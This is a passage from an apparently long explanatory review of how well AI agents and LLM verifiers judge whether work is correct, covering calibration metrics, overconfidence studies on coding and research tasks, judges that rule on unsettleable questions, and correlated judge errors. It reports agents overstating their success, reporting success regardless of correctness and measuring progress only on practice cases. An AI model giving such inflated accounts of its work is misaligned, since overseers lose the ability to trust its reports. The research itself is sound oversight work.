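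Testing the Django verifier on one correct solution would not have exposed its flaw, because it accepted the fix its author tried. Finding it requires a second correct solution that differs in something the task leaves open, such as which file to change. Incorrect solutions are less informative about this kind of flaw, because a verifier may reject them for a bad reason. They are still needed to find missing requirements, and one way to make them is to plant faults in a correct solution.

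The known cases also have to come from a source other than the agent's own reading of the task. For the customer list, a user could pick one real customer who appears twice and say which address is current. An agent that had the list in the wrong order would fail that test.

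## How well do agents judge whether they have succeeded?

If a task has no trustworthy test, a user can still ask the agent, or a second agent running on the same model, how likely the work is to be correct. The estimate is usually too high, by about 20 points or more in most studies that measured this. Many agents also gave wrong work nearly the same score as correct work.

### Three ways to score an estimate

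Suppose a reviewer reads ten attempts at the duplicate remover. It gives five of them a 90% chance of being correct, and three of those five are. It gives the other five a 60% chance, and one is correct. The reviewer's average estimate is 75%, but 40% of the attempts are correct, so it is overconfident by 35 percentage points.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts the estimates into groups, usually ten equal ranges between 0 and 1, and compares the average estimate in each group with the share that is correct:

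$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\big|$$

*n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of attempts in group *k* and *N* is the total. The gap is 30 points in the upper group and 40 in the lower one. Each group holds half of the attempts, so the ECE is 0.35. It equals the overall overconfidence because the estimates are too high in both groups. If they were too high in one group and too low in the other, the errors would partly cancel in the average estimate but not in the ECE.

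**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between each estimate *p*<sub>i</sub> and the outcome *y*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for correct work and 0 for wrong work:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

An attempt rated at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The ten attempts add up to 3.25, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.325. Lower scores are better, so this reviewer does worse than one that answers 50% every time, which would score 0.25.

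**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^+ = p^-)$$

where *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> are the two scores. The four correct and six wrong attempts make 24 pairs. The correct attempt scores higher in 12 of them, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Perfect sorting would give 1 and random scores 0.5.

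Subtracting 30 points from every estimate would cut the reviewer's ECE from 0.35 to 0.05. The AUROC would stay at 0.71 because the attempts would stay in the same order.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which required changes to 107 lines in four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. For each model, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points:

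- Before the work, it had only the task description and the code.
- During the work, it read the worker's trajectory at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
- After the work, it examined the finished patch.

In a second version of the post-work review, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The assessing agents could read and search files but couldn't run code.

| Model (success rate) | Estimate | Average | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
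|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
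| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Every Brier score in the table is worse than the 0.25 that an agent would get by always estimating a 50% chance of success. Agents were also more likely to be overconfident about failed attempts than underconfident about successful ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, but only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

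Besides being overconfident, these reviewers were hardly better than chance at scoring correct patches above wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 after the work was finished. A user who accepted the patches with high scores and sent the rest to a person would therefore have accepted many failures.

For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than later estimates, although the agent had less information. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the worker would have to know the exact name of an option in Chromium, the underlying browser software. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch that looks reasonable draws attention away from how hard the task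 is.

The evidence for this is weak. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. None of the differences is statistically significant. All three models worked on the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate experiments would be.

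Combining the estimates from before and after the work can improve discrimination without improving calibration, or the reverse. Taking the higher estimate gave GPT and Claude their best AUROC of any method (0.68 and 0.65) but also their worst ECE (0.44 and 0.46). Taking the lower one improved ECE compared with the ordinary review, but made the reviewer no better at telling successes from failures.

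Average confidence fell between the first and last checkpoints, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Claude's final average was 10 points below its actual success rate. The drop was not a useful warning of failure, because the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other.

Claude's confidence fell slightly further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so stopping the runs where it fell most would have discarded good work. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run. The agents became more confident again once the patch was finished. Claude's average estimate jumped from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% in the final review.

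### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

One task in the study was to make the book catalogue Open Library return a new identifier. The worker added one line, and the ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer that was told to look for bugs traced the data further and found that a later function would leave the identifier out. It put the chance at 25%, and the patch failed.

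This instruction lowered the ECE for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed attempts rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. The review took nearly twice as many steps and cost more than twice as much.

But when most patches are wrong, lowering every estimate improves calibration even if the reviewer has found no bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for working and failed patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones, so searching for bugs didn't help it tell them apart.

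Platt scaling, a simple method that fits a curve to convert raw scores into probabilities, did far better for GPT, cutting the ordinary reviewer's ECE to 0.01. That figure understates the error if the curve was fitted to the same tasks used to score it, but it shows that most of the problem was consistent overconfidence.

For Gemini, the estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on working ones. For Claude, they fell by 16 and 8. We would expect larger drops on failed patches if the reviewers were finding real bugs. The AUROC also rose for both models, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

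Asking for faults can also make a reviewer reject good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models that judged code without running it. Asking them to explain their verdicts and propose fixes reduced false acceptances but sharply increased false rejections. Such a prompt can lower both *f* and *s* in the base-rate formula.

### Agreement between models, and judging one's own patches

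Even when all three models made the same prediction, it was usually wrong. With estimates of at least 50% counted as predictions of success, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks before the work, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In the reviews that looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Kaddour and colleagues attribute the change to the instruction to look for bugs, but the reviews also took place after the work, so timing may explain part of it.

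On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches as more likely to be correct. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. Kaddour and colleagues interpret this as GPT favoring its own work and Gemini doing the opposite. A simpler explanation is that both reviewers found GPT's patches more convincing, perhaps rightly, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks. Even if reviewers do favor their own model's patches, that can't be the main cause of their overconfidence, because both were also overconfident about the other model's patches.

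### How solid is the 38-point gap?

The study used one benchmark, and some of its "failures" may be correct patches that flawed tests rejected. The engineers in OpenAI's later audit considered 34% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks flawed. If 34 of the study's 100 tasks were flawed, and the tests for each had rejected a correct patch from GPT, GPT's true success rate would be 69% instead of 35%, still below its average estimate of 73%. Under the same extreme assumption, Claude's rate would rise to 61%, and its estimates after the work would no longer be overconfident. The real effect is probably much smaller, but the published gaps between estimated and actual success may be somewhat too large.

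The sample is also small, with only 22 successes for Gemini. In the main experiment, each model assessed only its own work, so a different reviewer might do better. A reviewer that can't run the code lacks the most obvious way to check whether it works.

### When the worker rates its own progress

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models work on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimate their chances of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. Four OpenAI models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after submitting an answer than after the first tool call, contrary to the finding that early estimates are better.

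The results may differ because the worker rated its own progress in this experiment, whereas Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished run to a separate agent. An unfinished patch may look worse to that agent than to the one about to complete it.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine coding jobs in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. All the models remained overconfident even after seeing their own failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, which made the decisions worse than they could have been.

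### Reviewers that can run the code

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, let newer reviewers write and run their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 patches to Django at three levels of effort. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but Shen and colleagues classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed the stronger *SWE-ABS* tests.

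The reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. More effort helped. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and rejected two of the 35 correct patches at each level. If 83% of patches were correct before review, about 91% of those Opus accepted at high effort would be correct.

These reviewers gave verdicts rather than probabilities, so the study can't measure their calibration. Yes-or-no verdicts still have an AUROC, which is the average of *s* and 1 − *f*. The AUROC was 0.74 for Opus at high effort, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 when Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed finished patches without running code. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running tests, because the model was also newer and the patches were different.

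The actual rate of false acceptance may also be lower than 45%, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required what the failing test checks. Opus's memory of the official fixes also complicates the result. Opus could reproduce 67% of their new lines from the issue text alone, and it accepted wrong patches more often when it relied on what it remembered of the fix. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses this kind of review, though they preregistered the Opus experiment.

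In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, agents that ran the project's test suite were no less likely than other agents to deliver faulty work without noticing. The same was true of agents whose last test run passed.

### Newer models and longer tasks

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from their compiled versions and then guess their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%.

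Claude Opus 5, the clearest exception to the general pattern, usually underestimated itself, typically by more than 10 points. But its accuracy on these tasks was 96.8%, which left almost no room to overestimate, so the result doesn't show that it could recognize its failures. When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the PHP interpreter, both guessed about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%. A model that always guessed around 80% would also underestimate itself on easy tasks and overestimate itself on hard ones.

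*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of recent models. Fourteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, attempted 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours per task. Agents could test their work on the cases provided, but hidden cases determined the final score. Each model then predicted the final score of each of its runs from the run's log.

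All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. They also gave ranges that should have contained the score 80% of the time, but the score fell within the range in only 55% of runs and below it in 44%.

The agents were much better at comparing their own attempts. Cole and colleagues took eight attempts at each task and picked the one with the highest forecast. The gain over a random pick was 41% of what they would have gained by picking the attempt that turned out best. Within a run, agents chose to submit a version that scored on average less than 2 points below their best. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports confidence that is too high throughout but still useful for ranking. Asking an agent which of its attempts is best can therefore be somewhat useful, even if its predictions of whether an attempt will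 work are unreliable.

### Overconfidence outside software

Similar errors appear in research and business tasks. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents build models of investment returns and state the chance that each would beat a simple benchmark on new data. When agents expected success on simulated data, Opus had the smallest gap between its stated chance and actual success rate (59% against 41%), and Qwen3-32B had the largest (54% against 8%). The exact percentage added almost no information beyond whether the agent expected success. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) asked a supervising agent how often a repeated analysis would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only moderately with the real frequency when the data contained a true effect (0.34), and weakly when it didn't (0.18).

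Overrating one result can also misdirect later work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents that ran a series of experiments to speed up a model's training. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that wasn't real.

People who supervise agents also overestimate how well the agents have done. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants used a coding agent whose work could contain hidden defects. In 34 of 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

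### Why more checking may not help

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests that agents get plenty of feedback about their code but very little about whether it achieves the goal. An agent working with business software almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was correct. The software raised an error if the agent used a wrong field name, but not when the agent made up a rule to store damaged LED boards in the fridge.

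Cole and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The agents' final work scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, but they expected a drop of only 5.5 points. On two tasks that required a solution to work on unfamiliar machines or in new regions, they forecast scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. In half of all runs, agents mentioned that their work might not generalize, but their forecasts in those runs were just as inflated as in the others.

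The researchers also gave finished runs on two tasks another hour and told some of the agents to check every change against the provided cases. Those agents resubmitted their old version unchanged in 18% of runs, versus 3% without the instruction, but their scores were no better. Their checks used the same kinds of cases they had already prepared for. For instance, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to make a Python interpreter faster, but it sped up the practice programs instead and measured its progress only on them. Measuring again would have given the same misleading result.

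## What happens when a verifier rules on matters it cannot settle?

A verifier may be unable to settle a question because it lacks evidence or skill, or because the question calls for judgment and the verifier only applies a fixed rule. It can return a verdict anyway, and the user usually can't tell that verdict from a well-founded one.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) contrasts two kinds of criterion with the example of an agent that drafts a firm's disclosures. The firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A few lines of code can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps. But code can't settle whether a conflict is material, because that depends on how much the conflict matters. A program could only check something simpler, such as whether the disclosure mentions a conflict at all, and it would then approve every disclosure that does.

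A reviewer without the timestamps needs that evidence, and a more capable model would need it too. A reviewer that has the timestamps but miscounts the days around a public holiday lacks skill, so a better model or a calendar program would help. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of fifteen models in which a verifier's accuracy followed its own ability to solve the problem. But even with more evidence and skill, a reviewer cannot calculate whether something is "material". A person or an LLM judge has to weigh the facts, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

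### Can a model tell which criteria code can settle?

An agent that works under a regulator's rules meets some criteria that code can settle and others that need judgment, so something has to sort them before verification starts. Rhodes uses "over-claiming" for sending a judgment criterion to code, and "under-claiming" for sending a judge a criterion that code could settle. Under-claiming wastes a model call, which is visible on the bill. Over-claiming is harder to notice because the program reports compliance even though nobody has assessed it.

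Rhodes asked four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) to sort 832 criteria. A criterion counted as checkable if a fixed procedure could get the exact answer from stated facts without interpretation. On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.99. On 231 criteria from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, agreement was much lower, with kappas between 0.20 and 0.50.

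The models erred in different directions on this regulatory text. GPT-4o sent 74% of the checkable criteria to a judge, while Llama classified 37% of the criteria that needed judgment as checkable by code. The two models mostly disagreed about how mechanical a criterion had to be to count as checkable, and much less about which criteria were the most mechanical. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 criteria checkable and Llama called 145, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. Their kappa was 0.20, the lowest of any pair, largely because these totals were so different. It would have been only 0.23 if Llama had called all 41 checkable.

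Some models were less consistent on contested criteria than on clear ones. When Rhodes reworded the criteria neutrally, GPT-4o changed its answer on 44% of the contested criteria and 7% of the clear ones. For Opus, the figures were 33% and 5%. Sonnet and Llama showed no clear difference between contested and clear criteria.

On 73 criteria from the rules of a deployed credit agent, all four models tended to classify criteria as checkable by code, including between 29% (Opus) and 71% (GPT-4o) of those that needed judgment. GPT-4o had made this error on only 1% of the judgment criteria in the regulatory text, so a firm that chose it as the most cautious model on that text would have got the least cautious one on these rules. Rhodes suggests that such rules sound mechanical because they name database fields such as "customer_consent_logged".

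These rates come from only 24 judgment criteria, 20 of which are described in the rule set as needing both a fixed check and judgment. If those 20 are counted as checkable, four remain, and GPT-4o misjudged three of them and Opus one. The reference labels for the regulatory text are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them. When a person sorted 53 FINRA rules instead, the models agreed about as poorly as before, but all four now erred mainly by sending too much to a judge.

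GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. Rhodes later added a model trained to reason before answering, which over-claimed on 92% of the credit agent's judgment criteria, but it has only 14 billion parameters, so its result is weak evidence about current leading models. Rhodes is the paper's only author and works for the company Confidential Core AI, so independent replication would be valuable.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often without making their agreement reliable. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples to the prompt, the share of EU AI Act criteria on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. Across the regulatory text, 71 criteria became unanimous, but the shared answer was right for only 57.7% of them, while always answering "checkable" would have been right for 74.6% of them. With eight different but equally correct examples,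 the newly unanimous answers were right 75.9% of the time, so accuracy depended heavily on which examples Rhodes used.

### How COVER tests a check before using it

Rhodes's procedure, COVER, lets models nominate criteria for automatic checking and then tests the resulting checks:

1. Several models classify each criterion. COVER starts with those that all of them call checkable and tries others if the budget allows.
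2. A model writes a check, which consists of named facts to read from the record of the agent's action and a rule that code applies to them. For the deadline, the facts would be two timestamps and the rule that they lie at most three business days apart.
3. A structure test rejects checks that only repeat the question. A check for materiality might read one fact called "conflict_is_material" and return it, which leaves the whole judgment to the model that fills in that fact.
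4. A groundedness test requires the facts to come from fields that the agent can't write. A check that reads "customer_consent_logged" fails, because the agent sets that field and the check would only confirm the agent's own account.
5. A sensitivity test changes the facts and requires the verdict to change in at least one case. A check that approves everything fails.
6. An invariance test rewords the record neutrally and requires the verdict to stay the same.
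7. Code takes over the criteria whose checks pass all four tests. Everything else goes to a judge, including criteria whose checks crash.

The table compares COVER with trusting the models when they are unanimous. Precision is the share of the criteria sent to code that are checkable. Coverage, in Rhodes's sense, is the share of all checkable criteria that the method finds.

| Method | Criteria | Sent to code | Wrongly sent | Precision | Coverage |
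|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, regulatory text | 231 | 33 | 1 | 97% | 21% |
| Unanimity, agent's rules | 73 | 41 | 7 | 83% | 69% |
| COVER, agent's rules | 73 | 20 | 3 | 85% | 35% |

On regulatory text, requiring all the models to agree that a criterion is checkable is precise, because one cautious model is enough to block it. However, this rule leaves most of the checkable criteria to a judge. On the agent's rules, the models wrongly call the same criteria checkable, so no model blocks those mistakes.

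COVER reduced those mistakes from seven to three, mainly by sending less to code. Picking 20 of the 41 unanimous criteria at random would have left 3.4 mistakes on average. Rhodes reports that COVER missed its target of beating unanimity's precision while automating about as much. On the half of the rules reserved for a final test, the two had nearly the same error rate, with one mistake in 10 for COVER and two in 19 for unanimity. Rhodes also constructed the 36 records used to test the checks, and real records may be messier.

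A check can pass all four tests and still be underspecified. One of the credit agent's obligations has three clauses, but the check for it covered only one.

### Why agreement with a judge certified nothing

Before settling on these tests, Rhodes tried a more obvious one, in which COVER would accept a check if its verdicts matched those of a reference LLM judge. A model wrote the checks for 173 criteria from the EU AI Act.

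Checks for 43 criteria met the strictest standard of agreement, and 79% of those criteria were truly checkable. But for 16 of them, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, so a check that always returned that verdict would have matched it. All 16 were checkable, which raised the overall percentage. Of the other 27, 67% were checkable, only slightly more than the 62% among all criteria on which the judge's verdicts varied.

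High agreement shows that code can imitate the judge, but not that the criterion needs no judgment. If the judge classified a conflict of interest as material whenever the disclosure mentioned a sum of money, a program that searches for a currency sign would match it every time. A second judge that uses the same shortcut would approve the program too.

Asking a model the same thing repeatedly didn't help either. Rhodes had a model extract the facts for each check five times, and the consistency of its answers distinguished checkable criteria from the others no better than chance, though only 20 criteria reached this test. For one criterion, the model gave the same answer every time even though deciding whether the agent had given restructuring advice required judgment.

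### Do judges use "conflicting" and "insufficient"?

An LLM judge can avoid ruling on a matter it cannot settle if it is allowed to answer "conflicting" or "insufficient". *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether judges use these options on AVeriTeC, a set of real claims with evidence gathered by annotators. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. AVeriTeC labels the evidence as conflicting, but a panel of three older models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

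Newer judges made the same kind of error. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, they answered "supports" or "refutes" for 21% (Mistral Small 4), 29% (GPT-5.6 Terra), 30% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 48% (gpt-oss-120b). On 35 claims with insufficient evidence, they did so for 9% to 29%. These figures come from a prompt that explained in detail when to answer "conflicting" and gave three examples. When the prompt only named and briefly described the four verdicts, the judges gave one of those two verdicts for 59% to 64% of the claims with conflicting evidence.

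The judges could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu asked them separately whether the evidence pointed both ways and required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The question didn't work reliably enough with the other two models to draw a conclusion.

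Asking judges to list the evidence on each side before ruling corrected at most about half of their one-sided verdicts. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it removed 17 such verdicts but added 11 false reports of conflict on claims whose evidence pointed only one way. A confidence cut-off of 90% still let through 16 of the older panel's 28 one-sided verdicts. Voting also hid useful dissent in 13 of the 27 one-sided verdicts for which Xu had all three votes, because two judges outvoted one that had declined to take a side.

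All these rates are accurate only if AVeriTeC correctly labels which claims have conflicting evidence, and those labels are also judgments. Two people independently reviewed 20 claims to decide which ones should stay unresolved. One chose three and the other chose two, with none in common. Xu did not complete the larger review planned to follow this trial.

### Asking the same model a different question

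A model computing an answer may overlook a contradiction it would find if asked to look for one. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) took 91 tax cases and produced 108 variants with contradictory facts. In one variant, Alice and Bob file jointly in one sentence and separately in the next. Six models had to return the tax due, or no answer if the facts didn't determine it.

The four models that did well on the original cases still returned the original answer for 63% to 76% of the contradictory variants, and withheld an answer for at most 15%. When asked in a separate call whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same models reported a contradiction in 75% to 83% of those variants.

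Blocking the answer whenever the second call reported a contradiction lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 points. Solving each case three times and looking for disagreement exposed only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, but that comparison is weak because four of the six models ran at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical. The answer format may also explain part of the gap between solving and verifying, since the solver could return only a number or nothing and so could not mention a problem.

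The second call worked because the researchers acted on only one of its possible answers. The models claimed a fact was missing in 80% of the sound cases, so blocking every case where they made that claim would have made the system nearly useless. These models reported missing facts far too often, whereas Xu's judges used "insufficient" too rarely, so allowing a model to decline doesn't ensure that it declines in the right cases.

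The call also missed some kinds of contradiction much more often than others. The four stronger models caught 95% to 97% of contradictions between joint and separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependents. "Alice has a child" contradicts "Alice has no dependents" only if the child meets legal tests of age, residence and support, so some of these misses may be correct readings of the law.

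### Does a second verifier help?

The tax check used the same model as the solver, and it helped because it gave that model a new question to answer. A second verifier that answers the same question from the same evidence may add little, even if it is a different model.

Suppose two verifiers each accept 10% of wrong work, and work must satisfy both. If their errors are independent, they jointly accept 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose they share a blind spot that covers 8% of wrong work, perhaps because neither can see the customer list in the duplicate-remover example. Both accept everything in the blind spot. To reach 10% overall, each must also accept about 2.2% of the remaining 92%. If those other errors are independent, the joint false acceptance rate is

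$$0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.022^2 \approx 0.08$$

With 300 correct and 700 wrong attempts, adding the second verifier reduces the number of wrong attempts accepted from 70 to 56. If the two verifiers' errors were independent, only 7 would be accepted. If each verifier also rejects 5% of correct work independently of the other, about 83% of accepted work is correct, compared with 80% for one verifier and 97% for two fully independent ones.

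Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of overlap among nine LLM judges from seven developers. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is their average correlation. A correlation of 0 gives *k* independent votes, and a correlation of 1 gives a single vote. Kohli measured 0.39, so the nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes. The two verifiers with the shared blind spot have a correlation of 0.78, so they count as 1.1 independent votes.

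All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be defensible, because the reference answer was the majority choice of 100 people, and Kohli's sample included many pairs on which those people disagreed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar overlap among ten open-weight judges, which together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

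*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that a verifier can help greatly in a few cases without this showing up in an average. For example, a reviewer that can open the customer list might catch the outdated addresses even if it agrees with the first reviewer on almost everything else.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested several ways to apply more computation to the same evidence, using 300 AVeriTeC claims, each with its annotated evidence mixed with passages about other claims. In their multi-role procedure, the Tribunal, two roles propose quotations that support or refute the claim, and code confirms that the quotations are real. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows without knowing what the proposer said it showed. Finally, code either derives a verdict from the accepted quotations or abstains.

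| Procedure | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Qwen judge, 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| Same judge, majority of five readings | 196 |
| Tribunal with the 9-billion model in every role | 164 |
| 9-billion judge, overridden when the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 |
| Qwen judge, 27 billion parameters | 156 |
| Gemma judge, 31 billion parameters | 157 |

The added roles did no better than asking the same judge five times, and both gains were small enough that chance could explain much of them. The larger judges scored lower because they more often declined to rule. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the jail sentence without naming the men. The 9-billion-parameter judge accepted this as support, as did AVeriTeC's annotators, while both larger judges answered that there was not enough information. The larger judges arguably followed the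 prompt more literally. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed that prompt with the smaller model, which may have given that model an advantage.

Using an auditor from another developer did not make the Tribunal's errors more independent. Among claims that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge got wrong and on which the Tribunal reached a verdict, the Tribunal was also wrong on 24 of 52 with a Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with a Gemma auditor. The larger Qwen judge's errors overlapped more with the Gemma judge's (kappa = 0.78) than with the smaller Qwen judge's (0.52). The larger Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Someone choosing a second verifier should therefore compare its mistakes with the first verifier's on similar work, since having different developers is a poor guide to whether their errors will differ.

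The largest gain, 10 points, came when a Tribunal with the more decisive 9-billion-parameter model as auditor could override the reluctant 27-billion-parameter judge. This brought the larger judge to 186 correct verdicts, the same number the smaller one reached alone. Each procedure ran only once, on compressed open-weight models, and stronger models might behave differently.

Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotated evidence and left only the passages about other claims. The 9-billion-parameter judge still ruled on 43 of the 300 claims, and the Tribunal using the same model ruled on 38. Most of these verdicts matched the reference labels, perhaps because the models had memorized the facts or some passages happened to be relevant. Others had no basis. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the Tribunal quoted a passage about "a prank website called React 365". The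 code confirmed that the quotation was genuine, the auditor accepted it as evidence against the claim, and the Tribunal ruled the claim false.

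## What can calibration do for a verifier's confidence, and what can it not do?

A user who has some labelled cases can use calibration to convert a verifier's inflated scores into accurate probabilities. Calibration doesn't make the verifier better at telling correct work from wrong work, which takes more evidence or different training. It can also fail when the work being checked changes. Even an accurate probability of failure doesn't show whether intervening would help.

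### Converting scores into probabilities

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to cases with known outcomes. It takes a raw score *z* and returns the probability

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+c)}}$$

where *a* and *c* are the values that make the known outcomes most probable. If the verifier already states a probability, *z* is usually the logarithm of its odds.

The reviewer gave five attempts at the duplicate remover a 90% chance of being correct, and three were. It gave five others a 60% chance, and one was. The best fit has *a* = 1 and *c* = −1.79, which divides the odds by six. A score of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 60% (1.5 to 1), and a score of 60% (1.5 to 1) becomes 20% (1 to 4). Both now match the share of attempts that were correct, so the ECE falls from 0.35 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.325 to 0.20. The fit would be worse on new attempts, because ten cases are far too few to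 estimate the curve.

The AUROC stays at 0.71 because the conversion keeps the attempts in the same order, as any strictly increasing conversion would. A user who used to accept attempts scored above 75% could set the cut-off at 40% and accept the same five, but would now know that each has only a 60% chance of being right.

Temperature scaling is a simpler version that only divides the log-odds by a number *T*. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) applied it to a small verifier that predicts whether an agent's run will fail. For runs by the model GLM-4.7, the best *T* was 8.81, which turns a prediction of 99% into 63%. The ECE fell from 0.355 to 0.150. Temperature scaling can't move a score across 50%, so it could not have corrected the reviewer whose 60% should have been 20%.

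Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being correct. It sorts the labelled cases by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring one was correct less often. Suppose three equally large groups with scores of 70%, 80% and 90% were correct 30%, 50% and 40% of the time. The last two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 45%. Isotonic regression can follow irregular patterns that Platt scaling misses, but it needs more labelled cases. Merging also creates ties, so the AUROC may change slightly.

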